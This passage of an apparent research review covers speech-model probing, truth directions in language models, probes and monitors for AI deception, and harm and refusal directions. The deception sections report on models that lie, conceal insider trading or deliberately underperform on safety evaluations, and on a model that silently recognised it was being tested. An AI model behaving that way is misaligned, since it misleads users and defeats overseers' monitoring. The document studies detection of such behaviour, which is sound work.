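Here sim is the cosine, $\kappa$ is a constant, and the sum runs over all 101 candidates. A model that rates them all equally has a loss of 4.6. Because every candidate comes from the same recording, knowing who is speaking doesn't by itself identify the right one. It can help indirectly, since the same vowel sounds different when different people say it.

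HuBERT instead predicts which cluster each hidden frame of audio belongs to. An algorithm forms the clusters beforehand by grouping short frames, with no human labels. WavLM keeps this target but is trained with noise or a second speaker mixed into some recordings. *Profiling the Voice* (2026) credits this change with making WavLM robust to background noise. The change also rewards the model for telling the main speaker from others.

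Fine-tuning on transcripts is explicit supervision. It trains the network to output the letters of what someone said, so angry and calm readings of the same sentence have the same target.

HuBERT can learn some abstract categories from unlabeled audio alone. The p in "speak" sounds much like the b in "beak", yet English speakers treat it as the same sound as the p in "peak". Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) found in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* that probes could recover this grouping almost perfectly from HuBERT's transformer layers. Probes on a copy with random weights did much worse, though better than chance. All the recordings came from one speaker, so the result doesn't show how well the grouping holds across voices.

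### Speaker, pitch and emotion by layer

Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, probed every layer of 11 models with 12 to 48 transformer layers, using more than 330 hours of English speech from 1,327 people. For each clip, a small neural network predicted the speaker, the speaker's gender, the emotion, and whether the pitch, tempo and energy were high, normal or low. For five of the models, the table gives the best layer's accuracy on 23,603 held-out clips, with the layer number in brackets. Layer 0 is the output of the convolutional part.

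| Model | Transformer layers | Speaker | Pitch | Tempo | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 12 | 84.3% (3) | 93.2% (1) | 85.3% (8) | 93.2% (7) |
| HuBERT Base | 12 | 76.8% (0) | 92.6% (1) | 85.0% (9) | 92.3% (11) |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 24 | 96.0% (19) | 94.1% (1) | 86.4% (15) | 95.0% (15) |
| WavLM Large | 24 | 98.7% (3) | 93.6% (3) | 86.8% (20) | 95.7% (10) |
| HuBERT XLarge | 48 | 95.6% (6) | 92.8% (3) | 87.7% (48) | 95.0% (15) |

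The results only roughly fit the common summary of speech models, which puts acoustics in the early layers, speaker traits and emotion in the middle, and words at the end. Pitch peaks within the first three layers of every model, but tempo peaks in the second half, and in three models at the last layer. Accuracy on emotion tends to peak around the middle but changes little with depth.

Speaker identity fits the summary least well. In the 12-layer models, accuracy at identifying the speaker peaks by layer 3, but in several larger models it falls at intermediate depth and then rises again. In wav2vec 2.0 Large, it is highest at layer 19 of 24. The deep layers of these larger models therefore hold more than linguistic content, possibly because the models have to predict the hidden sound, which depends on the voice as well as the words.

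The emotion scores are less impressive than they look. About 84% of the corpus came from collections without emotion labels, and their clips were all counted as "neutral", so a probe that always predicted "neutral" would score at least 84%. The emotional clips came from separate collections, so a probe could also gain accuracy by detecting differences in recording conditions.

Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?*, give clearer evidence that information about words appears in later layers than information about the speaker. Their classifier learned how much weight to give each layer of WavLM Large. It relied mainly on the first 12 layers for speaker tasks and on later layers for tasks about phonemes and meaning. Layers 13 to 22 also formed a group that differed from the layers before and after it, which Ashihara and colleagues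 link to linguistic information. The small WavLM trained on 960 hours of audio has no such group. A model with the same architecture trained on 94,000 hours has one around layer 11, so the group may form only with a large amount of unlabeled speech.

### The same model before and after transcripts

In *Exploration of a Self-Supervised Speech Model*, Li, Mohamied and colleagues (2022) tested how fine-tuning on transcripts affects a model's information about emotion. They compared three versions of the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0: one pretrained only on unlabeled speech, one also fine-tuned on 100 hours of transcribed audiobooks, and one fine-tuned on 960 hours. They froze each version and trained small probes to recognise emotion from its layers.

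Li and colleagues used two collections of acted speech. In IEMOCAP, ten actors hold conversations in pairs, and the 5,500 utterances are angry, happy, neutral or sad. Wording and emotion are correlated in this collection, because a person saying "I hate you" is more often angry than happy. In RAVDESS, 24 actors say the same two sentences in eight emotions. A probe that used only the words would score 12.5%, which is chance, so any accuracy above that must come from how the actors speak. Li and colleagues also put different actors in the RAVDESS training and test sets, so the probe could not rely on one person's habits.

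The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the emotions, after 0, 100 and 960 hours of transcripts. Chance is 25% on IEMOCAP.

| What the probe reads | IEMOCAP, 0 h | 100 h | 960 h | RAVDESS, 0 h | 100 h | 960 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.6 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 70.4 |
| Last layer | 59.4 | 60.8 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 59.5 | 46.6 |
| Average of all layers | 64.9 | 64.7 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
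| Average without the last two | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 65.6 |
| Weighted average, learned weights | 65.3 | 64.9 | 65.7 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 65.1 |

Accuracy in reading emotion peaked at layer 6 on IEMOCAP and layer 5 on RAVDESS. The three versions of the model had similar accuracy up to the peak, and on IEMOCAP they remained similar until layer 11. After the peak on RAVDESS, accuracy was lower for versions trained on more transcripts, except in the last two layers, where the 100-hour version did best.

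Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to fine-tuning replacing information about tone with information about words, which also help to identify emotion on IEMOCAP but are useless on RAVDESS. The results for weighted averages of the layers fit this explanation, since fine-tuning on 960 hours of transcribed speech lowered the score by 3.4 points on RAVDESS and raised it by 0.4 on IEMOCAP. The last layer's results fit less well, because the same fine-tuning lowered the score by 7.8 points on IEMOCAP and 6.3 on RAVDESS, although the words could have made up for lost tone only on IEMOCAP.

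The improvement after 100 hours is also puzzling. Li and colleagues suggest that moderate fine-tuning balances acoustic and linguistic information, but linguistic information can't explain a gain of 6.7 points on RAVDESS. Their comparison of layers suggests another explanation. The pretrained model's last two layers are specialised for predicting hidden segments. After fine-tuning on 100 hours of transcribed speech, they were more similar to layers 6 to 10, where emotion is easier to read, but after 960 hours this similarity had mostly fallen again. A little fine-tuning may have undone the specialisation, before further fine-tuning made the last layers encode mainly words. The evidence for this is weak, because the very last layer changed only slightly after 100 hours.

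The best layer did about equally well on emotion in every version, so fine-tuning on transcripts didn't erase information about emotion from the network. But after fine-tuning on 960 hours of transcribed speech, much less of that information reached the last layer. Anyone who examined only that layer would underestimate what the model had learned.

Li and colleagues found that wav2vec 2.0, which is pretrained without labels, hardly tracked jitter and shimmer, the small irregularities that make a voice sound rough or strained. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, Li (2025) suggests that this is because the pretraining audio contains little emotional speech and because filling in hidden segments mostly rewards recovering the content from its context.

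Speech models can also lose information when they are trained without labels. Ashihara and colleagues trained one architecture on the same 2,300 hours of speech in two ways. They trained one version to identify speakers from labels, and the other with DINO, the label-free method from the work on photographs, to match different segments of the same recording. Phoneme probes had an error rate of 34.1% on the supervised version and 33.8% on the label-free one, against 4.3% on WavLM Large. WavLM Large is about 20 times bigger, which may account for part of its lead, but the first two differ only in their training signal. Both signals reward features that stay constant through a recording, whereas phonemes change throughout it. Using labels did hurt performance on another task, recognising what a speaker wants from a spoken command, where the supervised version scored 84.1% and the label-free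 one 88.5%.

Training on labels for one task can thus remove information that unlabeled training had kept, at least from the layers nearest the output. But whether the information remains seems to depend more on what the task rewards than on whether people made the labels.

### Lies and stress in the voice

Emotion often changes how a voice sounds, but whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, which may not affect the voice at all. The evidence that self-supervised speech features can detect lies is thin, and most of it comes from small collections of recordings.

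In *Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, Guo, Selvaraj and colleagues (2023) built a lie detector using 1,675 clips from a British comedy game show in which contestants defend true or false stories about their own lives. They trained small modules added inside the first four layers of wav2vec 2.0. The detector was right on 59.2% of clips, compared with 53.7% for always answering "lie". Its AUC was 0.525, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When they trained it on one gender and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell to 52.6%.

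The results across corpora are just as weak. In *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on one collection of lies and tested them on another, using courtroom videos, two laboratory collections and a game show. Over nine pairs, accuracy averaged 53.6% with wav2vec features and 53.4% with spectrograms, which are plain pictures of the sound. The best pair reached 63.6%, but on only 108 courtroom clips, and swapping its training and test collections lowered accuracy to 50.9%.

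Detectors can score higher when they are trained and tested on the same collection, but not always because they detect lies. The spectrogram detector was right on 75.8% of courtroom clips after training on other clips from the same collection. *Can lies be faked?* (2022) cites earlier work showing that this collection has a gender bias that a classifier can exploit.

Luna-Jiménez, Kleinlein and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Trustworthiness Recognition models from an aural and emotional perspective*, report a better result on new speakers. They used recordings of 34 people who described a picture truthfully or falsely, and never trained and tested on the same person. Features from a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 gave 67.7% accuracy, and 88 hand-designed measures of pitch, loudness and voice quality gave 66.0%. The margins of error are about five points, so neither set is clearly better. The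 wav2vec features scored only 54.1% on the validation data, so the higher figure may not be stable. The network had also learned from transcripts, so the study didn't test unlabeled training alone.

If such lie detectors respond to emotion, training the network on emotional speech should improve its accuracy. Luna-Jiménez and colleagues trained it further on RAVDESS, a set of recordings of acted emotions, and accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 68.1%. But acted emotions may not resemble the nervousness of someone lying. Removing background noise lowered accuracy to 63.8%, either because the filter removed useful detail from the voices or because the noise itself differed between lies and truths.

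Other detectors are designed to rely on correlates of lying. In *MuDD*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 130 students each choose a number from 1 to 10, then deny choosing it when a recorded voice asked about each number in turn. They trained voice or video models to imitate a model that read skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal. The one lie in each round was the one answer about the chosen number, so a strong response could come from recognising the number rather than from lying. In *Dynamic Emotion and Personality Profiling for Multimodal Deception Detection*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined HuBERT or WavLM speech features with video and text, and labelled every clip for emotion and personality. They treat fear of exposure as a sign of lying, though an honest person facing an accusation may also be afraid. Their detectors reached 64% to 67%, but these results don't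 show how much the voice contributed.

The voice seems to carry some cues to deception in some settings. *Acoustic-prosodic indicators of deception and trust in interview dialogues* (2018) reports a detector that achieved an F1 score of 72.8 out of 100 on interviews, better than people did. F1 accounts for both missed lies and false alarms. The detector used acoustic and prosodic measurements, so its score shows that the recordings contained a signal, but not that a self-supervised model would represent it. Wording may be at least as informative. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) pooled results from 97 datasets and estimated an accuracy of 74.4% for verbal methods, though on different recordings and texts from the 2018 study.

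A test of deception would need to separate lying from emotion, as RAVDESS separates emotion from wording. One of the laboratory collections in the 2024 comparison partly does this. Each of its 80 speakers tells a positive truth, a positive lie, a negative truth and a negative lie, so a pleasant or unpleasant tone doesn't reveal whether the speaker is lying. Detectors that used wav2vec features and were trained on other collections scored 50.0% and 50.9% on it. We would expect these scores if the features captured emotion rather than deception, but scores were low on the other collections too, so the design may not be the reason.

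There is even less evidence on stress. *Hybrid Handcrafted and Learnable Audio Representation for Analysis of Speech* (2022) introduces a self-supervised representation and five datasets of people speaking under mental or physical load. It describes stress as hard to detect because its causes vary and people respond to them differently. Datasets of this kind record how demanding a task was, but the same task can strain some speakers more than others.

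## Do base language models represent truth, and is that the same as representing deception?

There is good evidence that base language models separate true from false statements about simple facts, but much less that they represent lying. Nearly everything researchers have learned about detecting lies in language models comes from post-trained models. A language model's training text contains many statements about the same cities, medicines and events, and a false statement will usually conflict with them. This gives the model more information than speech features provide. Those features detect lies poorly, perhaps because a voice need not change when the speaker lies.

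### Why predicting text could reward tracking truth

True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that this pattern can be enough to produce a truth direction, even though next-word prediction doesn't reward truth itself. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text with this pattern. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps. Over a much longer period, it learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which lowered its loss on later words. They also found support for this account in pretrained language models.

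A made-up example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose half of all writers get 95% of their facts right and the other half get 50% right. A model that can't judge whether a document's first statement is true should give the second a probability of about 0.73 of being true. If the model can tell that the first statement was true, it should raise that probability to 0.79, because the writer is probably from the more accurate half. If the first statement was false, the model should lower the probability to 0.54.

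In this example, truth is useful only as a clue to who is writing, and other clues could be just as useful. Someone who writes that the moon landings were staged will probably make other claims that are common in the same circles, so learning what those circles say also lowers the loss. In a novel, a character's next line depends on what the character believes. A network could therefore learn to represent what is true, what people commonly say, or what the current speaker believes. These are all the same for a statement like "Paris is in France", so a direction found with such statements could represent any of them. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that probes meant to detect truth have sometimes picked up how probable a text is or whether it contains a negation.

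### The first truth directions

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth without telling the probe which statements were true. They took yes-or-no questions and wrote out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one version of each pair is true. They then trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, so as to minimise

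$$\big(p^+ + p^- - 1\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

averaged over all pairs. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time, which would satisfy the first term perfectly but cost 0.25. A probe that answers 0.9 and 0.2 costs only 0.05.

The method depends on truth being the feature that changes between the two versions. The word "Yes" or "No" also changes, so the method removes that difference by subtracting each group's average activation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent remaining feature need not be knowledge. For example, if each question included someone's opinion, whether that person would agree with the answer would change between the versions as reliably as whether the answer is true. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means true,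 because swapping the two labels gives an equally good solution.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labelled statements instead. They introduced the mass-mean probe, whose weights are the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, and found that it identified truth directions better than other linear probes. They concluded from plots, probes and interventions on the activations that large enough language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly.

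### The truth direction before and after post-training

Du and colleagues used the mass-mean probe to study how post-training affects the truth direction. They compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's instruct model, and a version that had gone through SFT only. Their statements were short and unambiguous, including 1,496 of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]." They read the activations at layer 12, at the input's last token (word or piece of a word). For each topic, they computed the direction from the other five. The table gives results for the instruct model.

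| Test topic | Instruct model's own probe | Base model's probe | Steering with own direction | Steering with base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translation | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.75% | 96.46% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.18% | 95.13% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
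| Scientific facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The truth probe trained on the base model works about as well on the instruct model as the instruct model's own probe does. The same was true for the SFT version and for a base and instruct pair from another family, Mistral-7B. This is hard to explain if post-training created the truth direction, since the base probe was trained only on the base model.

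The steering columns show how far adding or subtracting the direction shifted the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE", as a share of the largest possible shift. An effect of 0.90 could mean that, for false statements, the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" rose from −0.6 to 0.84, out of a maximum of 1. Steering the instruct model with the base model's direction worked about as well as using its own, so the instruct model's answers still depend on something close to that direction.

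On cities, the base probe was oddly less accurate on the base model's own activations (81.06%) than on the instruct model's (95.91%). Post-training may have moved the activations for true and false statements further apart, which would count as selection. But the probe's formula has no adjustable threshold, so its accuracy also depends on where the activations lie relative to zero. Measuring AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would distinguish between these explanations. The difference was much smaller on Mistral (93.78% against 95.82%).

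It is also unclear what the direction encodes, because Du and colleagues give two accounts of how they computed it. In one, the prompt includes four statements already marked "TRUE" or "FALSE", while in the other it contains only the statement itself. If the prompt included the marked examples, the activations could partly reflect the word that the model was about to write. Such a direction would transfer between models because both were about to write the same answer. The steering tests did include the four examples, which demonstrate how to judge statements, so they don't show that a base model uses information about truth when nobody asks it to, and Laubrock found base models that didn't use readable information about truth in their answers.

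### Where the model keeps its facts

Du and colleagues also tested whether post-training changes where a model stores facts. They paired a true and a false statement that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the false statement, replaced its activation at one layer and one token with the activation from the true statement, and recorded how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the swap affects the answer.

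The maps highlight the subject, the object and the last token. The base and instruct models' maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, and the SFT model's maps matched the base model's about as closely. One of the seven sets came from the SFT data, so the similarity extends to facts that post-training covered. But before computing the correlations, Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero and rounded the rest, so the figures mainly show that the highest values fall in the same places. Individual points still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

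Du and colleagues then moved activations between models. This nearly always worked from the base model to the post-trained one but often failed in the other direction. They take the failures as evidence of new representations, but the post-trained model might instead store the same fact in an altered form that the base model's later layers can't use.

For truth, they only tested probes trained on the base model and applied to the post-trained model. Testing the reverse could have shown whether post-training had added further representations of truth. Their results show that the direction for simple facts survives post-training, but not whether it is the only truth direction or whether it extends to disputed or unfamiliar claims. Their refusal direction changed considerably, so post-training does not preserve every safety-relevant direction.

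### From a false statement to a deceptive model

Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a faulty heater is safe. This false statement is an honest mistake if the assistant believes it, and a lie if the assistant knows about the fault. If a language model is the seller and hides the fault to meet a sales target, the model is engaging in strategic deception.

A truth probe responds to whether a statement is true, so it can't distinguish a mistake from a lie. It can also miss deception that contains no false statement, as when a seller praises a heater's design and leaves out a known fault. It can even miss a lie that happens to be true, as when a seller calls a heater safe while wrongly believing it is dangerous.

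Base models clearly represent some false statements as false. The truth experiments don't test whether the models represent a speaker's false belief, because sentences about cities and chemical symbols have no speaker. Testing whether base models represent characters' beliefs requires separate experiments, using stories in which a character believes something false.

Almost all the evidence on lies comes from post-trained models, and the tests of strategic deception require a model that can take on a task and pursue it. The term "base model" can obscure this. Al Zami and colleagues, for example, use it for an instruct model that they compare with a version fine-tuned to lie.

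Lying is also harder to define for a base model. A model is usually said to lie when it asserts something it believes to be false, where its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. An assistant may have such consistent assertions, but a base model may not, because it continues an encyclopaedia with one claim and a conspiracy forum with the opposite. It could still represent lying by the characters in its text. One could test this by running a base model on stories that differ only in whether the speaker knows the truth, and then applying a lie probe from the instruct model. None of the deception studies discussed here runs this test.

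### Probes for the intention to deceive

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a post-trained model, that responded to text about deception. Such a feature can respond to a passage about a con artist while the model is being honest, so its activation does not show that the model is lying.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the model's own intention instead. They gave a model the same factual sentence under two instructions, to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one, and trained a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends this method. Its version leaves out the last five tokens of the sentence. The probe is trained on activations from "The blue whale is the" but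 not "largest", so it can't learn whether the sentence is true.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe generalised well, with an AUC above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. But it sometimes flagged completely honest answers as deceptive, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. Such probes may partly detect whether a model is stating facts or inventing things.

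Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this kind on the instruct model Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the training facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. They also tested probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The standard instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative raised this to 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each set, with instructions that named a type of deception such as concealment or bluffing, raised it to 0.797. This last figure probably overstates how well the method would work in practice, because they chose each probe by its score on the test itself.

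Scores varied widely between the sets. The standard probe scored 0.984 when a model was instructed to convince someone of a falsehood. It scored only 0.374 on statements where pressure led a model to contradict a fact it knew, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised that score to 0.697. Yet probes trained on examples from the same set they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore differ between lies and honest answers in nearly every setting, but how they differ depends on the setting.

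### Lies that use the same words as honest answers

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four instruct models in seven settings. In one setting, the model receives a multiple-choice question about biosecurity or hacking and has to say only whether it knows the answer. A denial counts as a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it does know. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe that comes with the benchmark scores an AUC of 0.12 in this setting, far below the chance level of 0.5.

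A high score on this setting can mislead too. Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at the model's middle layer and obtained an AUC of 0.936. But 125 of the 139 lies consist of denying knowledge, so flagging every denial would give an AUC of 0.916 without reading any activations. At the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, their probe caught none of the lies.

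Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only answers with identical wording, such as "I do not know the answer." On Llama this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They tested two kinds of direction. Persona directions are the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. The knowledge direction comes from 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about private details that no one recorded, each followed by the same scripted denial. The table compares their AUCs with the 97.5th percentile for random directions. That percentile is well above 0.5 because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions.

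| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions, 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

With the words held fixed, the persona directions do little better than chance, except on Mistral. The knowledge direction does better on Llama and Mistral and slightly better on Qwen, but it fails on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. It indicates only whether the model knows the answer, so it isn't a deception direction. To detect a lie, someone must also check that the model denied knowing. A monitor might therefore catch some lies even if the model has no general representation of lying.

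The evidence for the knowledge direction is limited. The answerable and unanswerable questions differ in topic, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. Al Zami and colleagues tested the direction on models fine-tuned to know a user's gender and deny it. It scored 0.861 on Llama, where random directions reach 0.824, but 0.440 on Mistral.

Across all settings, the best of their detectors on Llama caught 47% of lies when they set the threshold to flag 1% of honest answers. None of their detectors caught half of the lies on any of the four models. The share of alarms that are real depends on how often models lie. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, 100,000 answers would contain 100 lies. The Llama detector would catch 47 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real.

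### Types of lie

Deception may not have a single internal signature. If it did, a probe trained on one type of lie should detect the others. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations and tested them on four settings from the benchmark. No type worked best in all four. Omissions worked best for detecting false denials of knowledge, and fabrications or exaggerations worked best for detecting lies about being human. Training on a mixture of all three types was never best.

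A probe trained on other lies scored 0.14 on the false denials at a shallow layer of Mistral and 0.13 at a deeper one. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents fabrications and false denials of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. The wording could also explain the low scores, if "I don't know" resembles the honest answers in the probe's training data more than the lies. They also compared ordinary activations of Gemma-2-27B with sparse autoencoder features. Logistic probes scored about the same on both, between 0.31 and 0.67 depending on the setting, so the features did not provide a clearer signal for deception.

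*Rift* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. A probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.0, and a detector built on one small model also worked on two others. The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and all the lies were ones they had been instructed to tell. Al Zami and colleagues got an AUC of 0.971 with an ordinary probe on held-out lies that Llama had been prompted to tell.

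One explanation consistent with these findings is that the probes mainly detect when a model has taken on the role of a liar. An instruction to deceive would produce that state in any language, whereas a model that denies having dangerous knowledge may be closer to its usual cautious state. Natarajan and colleagues' finding that the instructions matter far more than the facts is also consistent with this explanation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' insider-trading result is harder to explain, because their probe did very well even though nobody told the model to lie. But Al Zami and colleagues' probe, trained on the same kind of instruction pairs, ranked honest answers above lies on their insider-trading set. The role explanation therefore remains a hypothesis.

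Some of the test material may also be mislabelled. Al Zami and colleagues cite work by Cooney and colleagues (2026), who found that models fine-tuned to lie often don't hold the belief they supposedly deny. Such a model says something false but has no contrary belief for a probe to find. When Cooney and colleagues built models whose beliefs they had verified, detectors based on activations did much worse, while a judge that read the models' written reasoning still performed well.

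Steering could provide better evidence that a direction plays a part in deception. Al Zami and colleagues gave Llama an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it in 27 role-play scenarios. Adding a persona direction lowered the average disclosure rate from 0.48 to 0.20, and random directions did not have this effect. But the steered answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may have reduced honesty only by changing the style of speech. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found a mismatch between detecting deception and controlling it, so a direction that is good for one may be poor for the other.

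### How far developers trust activation monitors

Demand for such monitors is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for developers to read. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved from trying to explain networks completely towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

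One newer tool doesn't require researchers to specify in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Descriptions are judged by how accurately the activation can be rebuilt, so the method needs no labelled lies. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, though, and a description can read well and be wrong, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

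Anthropic now runs production monitors that build on tools for translating activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

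## Do base language models recognise harm, and where does refusal come from?

Unlike the truth direction, the refusal direction that Du and colleagues extracted changed with post-training. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to distinguish it from harmless ones and then decline, and post-training may affect these two steps differently. Pretraining encourages a model to learn the first step, because a report of a poisoning continues differently from a recipe, but it rewards declining only where someone in the text declines. A base model could therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still write out the instructions, because they seem to be the likely continuation of the document.

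### Harm probes on base models

In an early study, *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran base and chat models from five families on harmful questions from three public collections and on ordinary questions written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. At each layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the last token's activation to tell the two kinds of question apart. Accuracy passed 95% after the first few layers, and the base models did about as well as the chat models. The pretraining data for Llama 2, one of the five families, ended before ChatGPT's release, so its base model can't have learned the difference from ChatGPT's refusals.

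However, the two groups of questions came from different sources, so the classifiers could have relied on topic or style rather than harm. Zhou and colleagues point out that the classifiers did little better than chance on the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. But the embedding at the last position contains only the last token, so a classifier that relied on vocabulary would have failed there too.

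*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) controlled for vocabulary by training probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but "How can I kill a person?" is not. Tsatsos always tested a probe on kinds of prompt that were absent from its training data. A second test used OR-Bench, which contains 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The table also shows how each base model's probe performed when applied, unchanged, to the instruct model made from it.

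| Base model | XSTest, base (AUC) | XSTest, instruct (AUC) | Rotation of harm direction | OR-Bench, base (AUC) | Benign OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 33.6° | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 24.2° | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 17.4° | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.938 | 17.1° | 0.840 | 29% |

The best text-only classifier scored 0.728 on XSTest, well below every probe, so base models represent more than the presence of alarming words. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640, and the probe on Llama-3.1-8B was barely better. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged about a third of the benign prompts that sound dangerous, so they partly detect the appearance of harm. Tsatsos cites a similar result by Wang and colleagues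 (2026), who found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and did no better than counting words. However, the OR-Bench labels come from the benchmark's own moderation, so some of the apparent errors may be wrong labels.

The harm direction rotated by 17° to 34° between base and instruct models, yet probes trained on the base models worked almost as well on the instruct models. A 30° rotation has a cosine of 0.87, so by a simple estimate a base-model probe should keep 87% of the separation between harmful and harmless examples. Rotations of this size may not be specific to harm. In reasoning models that DeepSeek fine-tuned from the same bases, the harm direction rotated by 31° to 35°, and directions for unrelated properties rotated by similar amounts.

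Probes for moral content also work on base models. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models and their instruct versions, using a theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They computed a direction for each concern by comparing short descriptions of its violation with descriptions of violations of the other concerns or of social convention. This contrast is harder than harmful versus harmless because every description involves a violation. They tested the directions on Reddit posts labelled by people. They conclude that the moral structure emerges in pretraining and that post-training selectively changes it.

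*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked how OLMo-3 7B represents moral content across its public training checkpoints. The paper defines a "moral subspace" spanned by three directions, each derived from a different collection of moral and neutral texts. At step 1,000, this subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with the subspace at the end of pretraining, and the similarity later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace, lowering the similarity to 0.757, and preference optimization and reinforcement learning did not rotate it further. A probe for moral content scored 100% at every checkpoint, probably because the texts were easy to tell apart by their wording.

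A harmful request differs from a story about wrongdoing, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 85% of the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests lies outside the moral subspace. The studies of moral content therefore give only indirect evidence that base models recognise harmful requests. Tsatsos's probes give better evidence, but it reaches only the first of the four grades of evidence because Tsatsos did not test whether the models use the information the probes detect.

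### Harm and refusal as separate signals

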